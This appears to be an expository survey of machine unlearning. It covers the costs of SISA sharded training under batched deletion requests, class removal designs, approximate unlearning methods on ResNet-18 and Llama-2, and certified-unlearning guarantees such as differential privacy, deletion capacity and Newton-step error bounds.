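Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced the best-known way to make exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The owner prepares for erasure before any request arrives:

1. Divide the training data at random into S shards, with each point in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between models.
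3. Divide each shard into R slices. Train its model on slice 1 and save the parameters, continue on slices 1 and 2 and save again, and so on up to slice R.
4. To classify a new image, run all S models and take the label with the most votes.

To erase a point, the owner finds its shard and slice, loads the parameters saved just before that slice was added, and retrains from there without the point. The other S − 1 models never trained on the point, so they stay unchanged. This is exact unlearning if the reference is also a sharded model, because the result has the same distribution as SISA training on the retained set. It does not have the same distribution as a single network trained on the whole retained set. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that the guarantee assumes deletion requests do not depend on the models already released.

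Most of the saving comes from sharding. One request requires retraining on only 1/S of the data, and slicing saves at most another third on average, because the erased point is as likely to be in an early slice as a late one. Slicing also takes storage, since the owner keeps S × R sets of parameters. For a ResNet-18 with ten shards of ten slices, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, estimate this at about 4.5 gigabytes. At the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, that would cost between 10 and 26 cents a month, less than renting the cheapest graphics processor for about an hour.

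### The cost of K requests

Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed on three datasets that training time grows in proportion to the number of points, so they measure retraining effort by the number of points to retrain on. Ignoring slices for now, we assume that N points are spread evenly over S shards and that each request is equally likely to fall in any shard.

If the owner handles requests one by one, request i arrives after i − 1 others. Each of those fell in the same shard with probability 1/S, so that shard has already lost (i − 1)/S points on average. Removing one more leaves

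N/S − 1 − (i − 1)/S

points to retrain on. Adding this up from i = 1 to K gives the expected sequential cost:

E[C] = (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1)K − K²/(2S)

If the owner handles all K requests together, each affected shard needs retraining only once, however many of its points have to go. A given shard escapes every request with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The affected shards hold N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) points on average, and all K erased points are among them, so the expected batch cost is

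E[C] = N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For N = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and S = 20, the formulas give these numbers of points:

| Requests | Full retraining, one by one | Full retraining, batch | SISA, one by one | SISA, batch | Shards affected by the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,999 | 49,999 | 2,499 | 2,499 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 249,985 | 49,995 | 12,490 | 11,310 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 999,790 | 49,980 | 49,970 | 32,060 | 12.8 |
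| 60 | 2,998,170 | 49,940 | 149,850 | 47,640 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 9,979,900 | 49,800 | 498,800 | 49,800 | 20.0 |

Five requests mostly fall in different shards, so batching them saves less than a tenth of the retraining. Sixty requests average three per shard, so handling them one by one means retraining each shard about three times, and batching them cuts the retraining by two thirds. Beyond sixty requests, the amount of batch retraining can hardly rise because nearly every shard already needs it, while sequential retraining keeps growing with each request.

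The same saturation removes nearly all the advantage of sharding. For a single request, SISA retrains on a twentieth of the data. For a batch of 60, it retrains on 47,640 points, against 49,940 for an ordinary model, a saving of under 5%. For any large number of shards S, the saving falls to about 5% when the batch size K reaches roughly 3S, because (1 − 1/S)^(3S) is about e⁻³, or 0.05, so only about one shard in twenty is untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments.

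Slices lose their value in a similar way. A batch forces the owner back to the earliest affected slice in each shard. If a shard has many slices and k requests fall in it, the expected share of its training that the owner must repeat is roughly

1 − 2 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

This is two thirds for one request and 90% for three. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* describes a comparable effect in a clustering algorithm. With more points in one request, the algorithm is more likely to have to start again, and its running time approaches that of retraining.

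### What SISA saved in practice

Bourtoule and colleagues tested batches amounting to about 0.003% of each dataset, using 20 shards of 50 slices. The speed-ups below are relative to one full retraining for the whole batch:

| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up | Speed-up that sharding alone should give | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 | 3.0 | under 2 points |
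| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 | 1.7 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 | 1.2 | 19.45 points |

The loss on ImageNet is measured in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so dividing it among 20 models leaves each with few examples per class. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four points. Starting from a network already trained on public data helped more. When a network trained on ImageNet was adapted to CIFAR-100 in ten shards, the loss was about four points in ordinary accuracy and less than one in top-5 accuracy. But this approach assumes that nobody will ask to have the public data erased.

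More shards would raise the threshold of 3S but lower accuracy. Even on the simple datasets, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five points beyond 20 shards. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes this trade-off as unresolved.

Whether a real owner would stay below the threshold depends on the average number of requests per shard, which is the fraction of people who ask multiplied by the shard size. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google research suggesting about one request per million data points. With 30,000 points in a shard, that is 0.03 requests per shard, and SISA would save almost its full factor of S. California's deletion platform suggests a much higher rate, since its 550,000 users are about 1.4% of the state's population. If a company had trained a model with one record per Californian and 2,500 records per shard, a batch of requests from all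 those users would average 35 per shard, and sharding would save nothing.

### Large batches and whole classes

A class is far past the threshold. Spreading CIFAR-10's 5,000 dog images at random over 20 shards puts about 250 in each, so the owner has to retrain all 20 models on the 45,000 images that remain. A random subset of 5,000 images requires the same amount of retraining, because images are assigned to shards regardless of content. By the sequential formula, erasing the 5,000 images one at a time would mean retraining on almost 12 million points, equivalent to more than 260 full runs.

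The owner can avoid this for classes by assigning whole classes to shards. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, did so with 42,000 CIFAR-10 images, putting five classes in each of two shards or spreading the ten classes over three. Some of their designs also keep the classes in separate slices, and replay 30% of the earlier data in each new slice so that the model does not lose what it learned before. A last design adds a gate, a small network that looks at each image and chooses which shard's model should answer. These are the results with three slices per shard:

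| Design | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Initial training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 81.7% | 75.8% | 77.8 s | 69.9 s |
| Two shards, classes spread over slices | 67.2% | 60.0% | 44.3 s | 18.7 s |
| Two shards, classes in separate slices | 66.2% | 61.4% | 57.6 s | 16.7 s |
| The same, with a gate | 73.1% | 70.1% | 95.5 s | 17.3 s |
| Three shards, classes spread over slices | 56.2% | 48.7% | 37.5 s | 10.2 s |
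| Three shards, separate slices and a gate | 72.4% | 70.0% | 96.2 s | 11.2 s |

Part of each drop in accuracy is inevitable because the test set still contains the erased class. The larger loss, 14 points, comes from replacing one network with two shards, before anything is erased. Much of that loss probably occurs because a model trained on only five classes assigns one of those five labels to images of the other five, sometimes with high confidence.

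Separate slices were meant to reduce retraining time, because a class spread over every slice forces retraining from the first slice. They saved only two seconds with two shards, and with three shards they slowed retraining to 15.1 seconds.

The gate recovers much of the accuracy but breaks the guarantee of exact erasure. Mahi and colleagues leave it unchanged after an erasure because it learned shard numbers and no class labels. But it learned them from all the images, including the erased dogs, so the dogs still influence which model classifies an image. Bourtoule and colleagues had warned about this and recommended combining the models by a rule that uses no training data. To keep the erasure exact, the owner would have to retrain the gate too, and its training accounts for a large part of the extra time in the table.

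The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes ARCANE, a 2022 design that goes further and trains one sub-model per class. Erasing a class should then require little more than discarding its sub-model. Neither arrangement helps with erasing a random subset, since 60 random images would almost certainly include some from all ten classes.

### Putting likely requests together

Classes are one basis for grouping. *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (2024) also lists partitions by the similarity of the data. Points could also be grouped by how likely their owners are to ask for erasure. Suppose that half of all requests concern a tenth of the 50,000 images. With random shards, a batch of 20 requests means retraining on about 32,060 points on average. If that tenth is kept in two shards of its own, ten requests fall in those two and the other ten are spread over the remaining 18, which lowers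 the average to about 24,570.

Bourtoule and colleagues' version also makes the risky shards smaller. It sorts the points by their probability of erasure and fills each shard until its expected number of requests reaches a set limit. They tried it on SVHN with three imaginary countries, one of which held 10% of the data but would send about half of the requests. It produced 19 shards and reduced expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for uniform shards.

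This depends on a good forecast of who will ask for erasure, and people who ask tend to have something in common. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, suggest that younger users might ask more often, and *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) gives the example of people with more education. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge that people may want to withdraw when models are unfair to their group, and that grouping their data could make predictions less fair. Under the voting rule, if one shard out of 20 holds nearly all of a group's data, the other 19 models can outvote the only one that predicts well for that group, and each batch of erasures weakens that model further.

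S K and colleagues instead group similar and influential points together, using a preliminary network trained for three passes to estimate each point's influence on predictions. Erasing the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10 then affects two or three of ten shards. Each retrained model also learns from the unaffected models' predictions, to regain some of the accuracy lost by training on a single shard.

Affecting fewer shards saved almost no time. Across the tests, unlearning took between 6.7% less and 6.4% more time than with SISA. On CIFAR-10 it took 81.2 minutes, longer than the 59.9 minutes initially spent training all ten shards. The extra learning from other models may explain this, but the paper does not separate its effect from that of affecting fewer shards. This learning also means that if a later request concerns a shard whose model helped to train others, the owner must retrain those as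 well, and any models that learned from them. If requests are frequent, this could undo the benefit of the grouping.

### Repeated rounds with approximate methods

For approximate methods, how much computation batching saves depends on which data the update uses. Batching saves little for gradient ascent and random relabelling because they process only the erased images, and one pass over 5,000 images takes about as much computation as five passes over 1,000 each. Fine-tuning processes the retained set, whose size hardly changes, so five rounds take about five times as much computation as one. The stochastic version of CureNewton draws a fixed number of retained images however many the owner wants to erase, so batching saves as much as it does for fine-tuning.

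Besides their five-round tests on ResNet-18, Bui and colleagues ran similar ones on Llama-2, trained on the AG-News collection of news articles. They erased one of its four topics in three rounds, and in a separate test removed random examples in each round. The table gives final accuracies for Llama-2, in per cent, and the average time per round for both models:

| Method | Topic: erased | Topic: retained | Random: erased | Random: retained | Llama-2, seconds | ResNet-18, seconds |
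|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 4,792 | 125 |
| Original model | 98.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 95.5 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 59.2 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 97.9 | 4,642 | 19 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 105 | 6 |
| Random relabelling | 0.0 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 145 | 3 |
| SCRUB | 9.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 6,796 | 72 |
| Stochastic CureNewton | 16.5 | 89.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 85 | 42 |

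The fastest methods on ResNet-18 also did the most damage. After gradient ascent, Llama-2 was right about a third of the time on the three remaining topics and a quarter of the time in the random test, which is no better than guessing. Stochastic CureNewton came closer to retraining, but its accuracy on the erased topic had a standard deviation of 15 points over three runs. On ResNet-18, it also failed to erase part of the class, whereas SCRUB removed all of it.

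These times put the case for waiting in a different light. On ResNet-18, five rounds of stochastic CureNewton take about 209 seconds and five of SCRUB about 362. An owner who collects all five groups can retrain once in 125 seconds and get an exact result. The approximate method is cheaper than a single retraining only if the number of rounds r satisfies

r × (time per update) < time to retrain

which allows two rounds of stochastic CureNewton on this model and one of SCRUB. On Llama-2, the same condition allows 56 rounds of stochastic CureNewton and none of SCRUB. SCRUB is slower than retraining there because retraining takes only one pass over the retained data, and SCRUB has to process the erased data as well. For a model that is quick to train, an owner who can wait has little reason to accept an approximation.

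The experiments do not show whether erasing images in several rounds does more damage than erasing them in one batch. Bui and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate, but they did not erase the same 5,000 images from the same ResNet-18 in one operation. Without that comparison, their results cannot separate the damage caused by repetition from the damage a method would cause anyway.

### The price of waiting

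While requests wait, the model continues to use data that people have withdrawn. Suppose that two requests arrive each day for a model trained on 50,000 points, and that the owner either uses SISA with 20 shards or retrains one ordinary network. These are the expected costs, with the waiting time measured up to the start of a run:

| Time between runs | Requests per run | SISA: points per day | Full retraining: points per day | Average wait |
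|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 | 5,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 1 day | 2 | 4,870 | 50,000 | half a day |
| 7 days | 14 | 3,660 | 7,140 | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 60 | 1,590 | 1,660 | 15 days |

Sharding saves about 90% of the computation if the owner has to act on requests within a day. If the owner can wait a month, it saves almost nothing and lowers the accuracy of every prediction made between erasures. With full retraining, doubling the interval between erasures halves the computation and doubles the average wait, so there is no obvious best interval, although legal deadlines limit how long it can be.

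*ERASER* (Hu, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes the risks that a service answering queries all day faces if it unlearns immediately or waits. If the service stops to unlearn after each request, someone with data in the training set can block it by sending a new request whenever the last one is finished. If it lets requests accumulate, an attacker can meanwhile run membership inference against people who have already asked to be removed. Poisoned data can also keep triggering errors, and the service continues to use copyrighted work.

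ERASER uses SISA's votes to decide which queries the service can safely answer before unlearning the pending data. For each query, it assumes that every model with a pending request in its shard will change its vote in the worst possible way. If the winning label would still win, the answer cannot depend on the pending data, and the service releases it at once. Suppose 14 of 20 models vote "ship", four "aeroplane" and two "bird". If pending requests affect four of the models that voted "ship", moving their votes to "aeroplane" gives ten to eight, and "ship" still wins. If they affect six, "ship" would lose eight to ten, so the service has to hold the answer back. In one variant, the first query that fails this check triggers unlearning of the whole batch.

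Hu and colleagues report savings of up to 99% in query delay and 31% in computation, compared with a service that schedules unlearning without regard to queries. The voting rule keeps the computational saving modest, because even a unanimous vote fails the check once more than half the models could change their votes. With 20 shards, about 14 scattered requests are enough to reach that point, and batching 13 or 14 requests saves only about a quarter of the sequential cost. The large savings in the earlier table begin at batch sizes that ERASER cannot certify.

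The protection also works only against attackers who see just the final label. Someone with access to the separate models, or to their probabilities, could still learn about the pending data. An unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the owner has erased anything. Hu and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring immediate erasure, which is stricter than the one-month limit in the French guidance. On their reading, keeping the data in the model during the wait would be unlawful.

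Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues remove data without retraining right away. Their method, S³T, adds small sets of trainable parameters to the layers of a pretrained network. It trains one layer's set on slice 1, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To erase a point in slice 3, the owner switches off every set trained on that slice and keeps using the rest of the model. Erasing a point in slice 1 would switch off every set, so the owner trains several copies with the slices in different orders and uses the best one that remains. The owner has to retrain from scratch only when no shard has a usable copy left.

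With five shards of four slices each, SISA should last for about 46 random requests on average if it falls back on saved parameters instead of retraining, and S³T with four orders should last for about 72. On CIFAR-10, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that handling 1,000 requests was 2.8 times faster with S³T than with SISA, and 25 times faster than retraining fully after each request. A model's owner could get the same 25-fold saving by retraining fully once every 25 requests, but people would then have to wait for their data to be erased. S³T removes the data at once, but it needs more training at the start, and the model loses accuracy as its slices are lost. It can also erase only the data used to adapt the network, not the data used to train it initially.

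The harm from a delay depends on what is in the queue. Leaving the influence of one typical photograph of a ship in the model for two more weeks may change no prediction at all, but a planted yellow square could let an attacker misuse the model every day during that time. An owner who keeps a queue would do well to let some requests trigger a run immediately. With full retraining, everything else in the queue can be erased in the same run without extra computation. With SISA, this is true only of requests in the shard being retrained.

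## What guarantees hold as the batch grows?

Full retraining gives the same guarantee for a batch of 5,000 images as for a single one. An approximate update leaves the model somewhat different from a retrained one, and this difference tends to grow with the batch. Certified unlearning comes with a proven limit on how well anyone could tell the two models apart. Most of the proofs apply to convex models, such as linear and logistic regression, where training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

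### What a certificate promises

An unlearning algorithm M is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(A(D), D, D_e) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D \ D_e), D \ D_e, ∅) ∈ S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The first probability concerns the model after erasure. The second concerns a model retrained without the erased set and then put through the same procedure with nothing to erase, which in practice means adding the same kind of noise. Small values of ε and δ mean that the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models.

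Suppose an attacker sees one model that is equally likely to come from either procedure. The attacker's guess about its origin is right with probability at most

(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Ignoring δ, the limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73.1% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. It applies to every attack on the released model, including membership inference and probes of its features.

A small error in the parameters does not guarantee that a record's influence has been erased. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, repeat an example by Guo and colleagues in which a linear regression coefficient is exactly zero when one record is absent. An approximate update to remove that record may leave the coefficient at 0.0001, which hardly affects any prediction but reveals that the record was in the training data.

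The model owner can hide the difference between the updated and retrained models by adding noise. Suppose the updated parameters lie within a distance r of the retrained ones, and the owner adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter. The two noisy models are at least as hard to tell apart as single draws from N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1), with μ = r/σ. The best possible guess about which model is which is therefore right with probability at most Φ(μ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This limit is 69% if σ equals r, and 52% if σ is ten times r. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* uses μ as the certificate, which it calls Gaussian certifiability. For an (ε, δ) certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a formula in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* sets σ at about 9.6 times r. Under either certificate,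 if a larger batch doubles r, the owner has to double σ to keep the same guarantee.

### Protection for one point and for a group

Differential privacy places a similar limit on training itself. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one point,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

An owner who trained this way can answer a request to erase one point by leaving the model as it is, because it already resembles a model trained without that point. For a second point, the owner has to apply the inequality again, which multiplies the probability by another e^ε. After m points the guarantee has weakened to

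ε_m = mε and δ_m = δ (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

If ε is 0.01 for one point, it is 1 for 100 points and 10 for 1,000. At ε = 10, the limit on an attacker's accuracy is 99.995%, which is almost no protection. To keep ε at 1 for a batch of 5,000, the owner would need an ε of 0.0002 for each point. With Gaussian noise, μ also grows in proportion to the batch size m, so the owner needs m times as much noise for the same certificate.

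These bounds are the same for 5,000 dogs as for 5,000 random images, because they allow for the worst case, in which every erased point pushed the parameters in the same direction. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, instead fit the noise to the particular request. At training step k, with learning rate η, they measure the group's influence as

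Δ_k = η ‖Σ ∇ℓ(w_k; x_i, y_i)‖, summed over D_e

The formula adds up these values over the training run, giving less weight to early steps if the loss is strongly convex. The sum of 5,000 gradients of length 1 has a length of about 71 if they point in unrelated directions and 5,000 if they all point the same way. The formula therefore suggests that erasing a class needs more noise than erasing a random subset of the same size, although the difference would be smaller early in training, when the gradients of most images still point the same way.

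For models trained without noise, this exact calculation needs the group's summed gradient at every step. The owner knows the classes in advance and can keep a running total for each one during training. This isn't possible for a random subset, because nobody knows beforehand which points people will ask to erase. The owner can instead add up the separate totals for each point, which gives a valid certificate but loses the benefit of gradients that cancel.

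### Deletion capacity

More noise makes the model less accurate, so there is a limit to how much an owner can erase under a certificate. Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity in 2021 to measure this limit. Let F(w) be the expected loss of model w on a new example from the population that supplied the original data, and let F* be the lowest loss that any model of that type can achieve. The capacity for a permitted excess loss α is the largest m for which

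E[max F(unlearned model) − F*] ≤ α

where the maximum is over every erased set of at most m points. The certificate must also hold for all of these sets.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined how this capacity depends on the number of training points n and the number of parameters d, when the owner keeps nothing from training except the model. Up to constant factors, it is

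m ≈ nεα / √(d log(1/δ)) for convex losses

m ≈ nε√α / √(d log(1/δ)) for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction

Differentially private training reaches these values without changing the model when a deletion request arrives. The convex bound is tight, because for at least one loss function, no certified algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor without storing additional information about the data.

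The proof that the capacity is achievable shows where each quantity comes from. The excess loss of the private training algorithm is at most of order

1/√n + m√(d log(1/δ)) / (εn)

The first term is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample. The second is the error added by the noise, and it grows with m because of the group effect. Setting the second term equal to α and solving for m gives the convex formula.

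For n = 50,000, ε = 1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a capacity of about 74 points for a model with 100 parameters, 7 for 10,000 parameters and fewer than one for a million. The unknown constants could change all these numbers, so the ratios between them are more informative. Doubling the dataset doubles the capacity, so the owner can erase the same share of the data. To erase a tenth of the data from the model with 100 parameters, the owner would have to permit an excess loss almost 70 times as large or accept a much higher ε.

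Sekhari and colleagues showed that algorithms that store additional information can handle strictly more deletions. The Newton update is one of these algorithms because it uses gradients and the Hessian. Huang and Canonne point out the risk that someone could steal the stored information.

### How the Newton error grows

Kuang and Xia prove that, for a fixed number of parameters, erasing m of n training points with one Newton update gives a model whose distance from the retrained model is at most of order (m/n)², up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds simultaneously for every erased set up to a size limit, provided that the limit's share of the data goes to zero as n grows. Erasing ten times as many points can therefore increase the error a hundredfold.

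A model with one parameter b shows this. Suppose that it gives every image the same probability, 1/(1 + e^(−b)), of being a dog. With 5,000 dogs among 50,000 images, training sets this probability to 10%, so b is about −2.197. If the owner erases m dogs, retraining changes b by log(1 − 10m/n), while one Newton step changes it by −(10m/n)/(1 − m/n). The table gives the remaining distance from the retrained value of b:

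| Dogs erased | Share of all images | No update | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 0.0000000007 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.105 | 0.0044 | 0.000008 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 0.693 | 0.167 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 10% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Erasing 500 dogs instead of 50 multiplies the error after one step by 108. After a second step, the error is roughly 0.4 times the square of what it was after the first, so the second step helps a lot when the error is already small and much less when half the dogs are erased.

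With every dog erased, the retrained probability is zero, which no finite b can produce. The theorems avoid this by requiring a penalty on large parameters. If the owner adds b²/2 to the summed loss, the retrained value of b is about −8.6. One Newton step reaches only −3.3, and it takes eight steps to get within about 0.01 of the retrained value.

Erasing 5,000 random images is far easier in this model. The number of dogs among them is typically within about 20 of 500, so the retrained b differs from the original by around 0.005, and one step leaves an error of roughly 0.00001. The rate (m/n)² describes the error for the worst erased set of a given size, and the error for a random subset can be much smaller.

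### As many parameters as data points

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, study models in which d grows in proportion to n. Up to logarithmic factors, they bound the error after t Newton steps by

(m³/n)^(2^(t−2))

The bound is √(m³/n) after one step and m³/n after two. For a single erased point (m = 1), the one-step bound is 1/√n, compared with 1/n² in Kuang and Xia's setting.

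Zou and colleagues use a strict certificate with δ = 0 and add noise of total length about dr/ε, which in their setting changes a typical prediction by about dr/(ε√n). After one step, r is about 1/√n, so the change is about d/(εn), which does not shrink as the dataset grows. One step is therefore not enough to delete even a single point. After two steps, r is about 1/n, and the change in predictions falls towards zero. Two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions, but more may be needed if that number grows with n. Their simulations suggest that the error after one step grows like m rather than the bound's m^(3/2), so the bound may be pessimistic for large batches.

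*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* reaches a different conclusion with the same error bound. It uses Gaussian noise with a total length of about r√d/ε, where ε now stands for the ratio μ. For 10,000 parameters, this is a hundredth of the length required by the strict certificate at the same numerical ε. The effect on predictions then vanishes after one step, as long as m grows more slowly than n^(1/4).

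The dispute over one step or two is thus about which certificate to require. With δ = 0, no event, however rare, may be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Gaussian noise cannot meet that condition, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit far from the centre. Gaussian certifiability allows large ratios for sufficiently rare events. An owner who accepts this can add less noise, but ε does not mean the same thing in the two certificates.

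The paper's simulations with logistic regression support the calculation for one step. They increased n and d together from 500 to 5,000 and erased 1, 5 or 10 points. With the noise that Zou and colleagues use, the difference in loss from the retrained model stayed almost constant. With Gaussian noise, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

### Deleting a fixed share one point at a time

A model can also lose a large share of its data through a long series of single deletions. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) proves that Newton updates can stay close to the retrained model throughout, even when the number of deletions T is a fixed share of n. The result allows d to grow in proportion to n, as does the one by Zou and colleagues.

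The number of steps depends on two choices. The owner may or may not keep a private copy of the model without noise as the starting point for the next update. The certificate may cover each released model separately or all of them together, which matters when an attacker can compare releases. The noise is the standard deviation per parameter, up to logarithmic factors:

| Private copy allowed? | Certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion | Noise |
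|---|---|---|---|
| yes | each release separately | 1 | 1/√n |
| yes | the whole series | 2 | √T/n |
| no | each release separately | 2 | 1/n |
| no | the whole series | 3 | √T/n |

Without a private copy, each update starts from a noisy model and needs an extra step to remove the noise's effect. Certifying the whole series of T releases requires more accurate updates because an attacker can combine evidence from all of them. The paper also proves that, for its update rule and its choices of noise and accuracy, fewer steps would not be enough in the worst case.

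In simulations with 1,200 records, 300 parameters and 300 deletions, the last update in the strictest setting began at a distance from the retrained model of about 3,300 times the permitted error. One step reduced the distance to about 139 times the permitted error, and the final model was well within the limit. In a separate test of 3,000 deletions, 14 needed more steps than planned.

One step can be enough here because deleting a single point moves the minimum very little, so each update starts close to its target. But deleting 5,000 points one at a time is still inefficient, since it would take between 5,000 and 15,000 Newton steps. In the one-parameter example, deleting all 5,000 dogs at once took eight steps to reach the retrained model.

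### Noise for a series of releases

Repeated releases also require more noise. If an owner releases almost the same model many times with fresh noise each time, an attacker can average the releases and remove much of the noise. Kuang and Xia (October 2026) compare this approach with a random walk, which keeps the noise from the last release and adds a small new amount.

In both versions, each update takes one Newton step from the original model. Let e_t be its error at release t. Independent noise has to hide the whole of e_t every time. With a random walk, the earlier noise is common to successive releases, so the new noise only has to hide the change e_t − e_(t−1). To certify the full series at level μ, it is enough that

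Σ ‖e_t‖² / τ_t² ≤ μ² for independent noise

Σ ‖e_t − e_(t−1)‖² / σ_t² ≤ μ² for a random walk

where τ_t is the standard deviation of the noise at release t, and σ_t is that of the newly added part.

After m single deletions, the bound on the error is proportional to m². If a model is released after every deletion, with independent noise of the same variance each time, that variance must be proportional to 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + M⁴, or about M⁵/5, where M is the total number of deletions. Releasing only the final model requires a variance proportional to M⁴, which is smaller by a factor of about M/5. For 100 deletions, releasing every model takes about 20 times the variance, or about 4.5 times the standard deviation. The random walk ends with almost the same variance as a single final release, since its small changes add up to the same total.

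Kuang and Xia tested independent noise and the random walk on 24,000 credit-card records with 16 deletions, and the random walk's results stayed closer to those of retraining. In a simulation with up to 128,000 records and 1,974 deletions, as the dataset grew, errors rose with independent noise and fell with the random walk.

These results give an owner another reason to process deletion requests in batches. With independent noise, one release after 100 deletions needs much less noise than 100 separate releases. With a random walk, that advantage almost disappears, so the owner can process requests as they arrive with little loss of accuracy.

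### Requests that respond to the model

Many guarantees assume that people choose which data to erase without knowing the random choices made in training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* points out that a published model can influence what people ask to erase. For example, if security researchers publish an attack that identifies people in the training data, those people have a reason to request erasure.

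Sharded training can lose its guarantee of exact erasure when deletion requests depend on the published models. Suppose someone works out from those models which 2,500 of 50,000 images are in shard 1, and the owners of those images all withdraw them. Unlearning empties shard 1 and leaves the other 19 models unchanged, but retraining from scratch would spread the remaining 47,500 images over all 20 shards, so the erasure is no longer exact. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* used such a dependence to design a practical attack on SISA and demonstrated it on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

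Batching does not prevent adaptive requests, because everyone in the queue could see the current model before asking. Some methods are still safe because their training is deterministic and they draw noise only after a request arrives, so earlier releases reveal no random choices on which the new guarantee depends. Their error bound must also hold for whichever data people ask to delete, as Kuang and Xia's does. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* fixes the order of deletions in advance and leaves adaptive requests as an open question.

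For other methods, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* proposes hiding the random choices with differential privacy. The owner of a sharded model could publish only noisy combinations of the shards' predictions, so that nobody can learn much about which images went to which shard. The theorem requires privacy only for these random choices, not for the training images. With this protection, a method that has a guarantee for independent requests gains a somewhat weaker one for adaptive requests. In the paper's tests, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop its attacks.

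### Do the theorems cover a whole class?

The table shows which erased sets each result allows, whether they include a class that makes up a tenth of the data, and what the accuracy promise compares:

| Result | Erased sets allowed | A class with 10% of the data? | Accuracy relative to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Canonne | any set within the capacity | only if the capacity is that large | the best model for the original population |
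| Kuang and Xia | any set that is a vanishing share of the data | no | a retrained model |
| Zou and colleagues | any set of fewer than about n^(1/3) points | no | a retrained model |
| *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* | any set of fewer than about n^(1/4) points | no | a retrained model |
| *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* | a fixed share, in an order independent of the data | no | a retrained model |
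| Benarroch and colleagues | any specified group | yes | no general promise |
| *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* | any sequence | yes | no general promise |

Kuang and Xia, Zou and colleagues, and *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* put no condition on the labels of the erased points, so the class of 5,000 dogs is excluded only because it is too large. For n = 50,000, n^(1/3) is about 37 and n^(1/4) is about 15. These are growth rates, not exact limits, but 5,000 is far above both. A small class could qualify, such as 20 photographs of one person among a million. The models in these proofs make each prediction from a single weighted sum of features, so the proofs would suit a separate yes-or-no classifier for each person better than one classifier for everybody.

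*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* has the opposite restriction. It allows an owner to delete a tenth of the data, but the choice of records cannot depend on their labels. The proof assumes the remaining records are independent draws from the original population. That assumption is reasonable after 5,000 random deletions but false after the owner removes every record labeled dog.

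The accuracy requirement in deletion capacity does not suit erasing a class. The expected loss F is measured over the original population, including the erased class, so even a retrained model's unavoidable errors on that class count as damage. A certified model must resemble one that never learned to recognise the class, so if the permitted loss α is small, the deletion capacity may have to be smaller than the number of examples in the class. This conflict hardly arises for a random subset.

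Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one makes more sense when a whole class is deleted. If their losses are close, the unlearned model does about as badly on new dogs as a model retrained without dogs, and about as well on everything else. But the loss is averaged over the whole population, so a difference confined to dogs shrinks to a tenth of its size.

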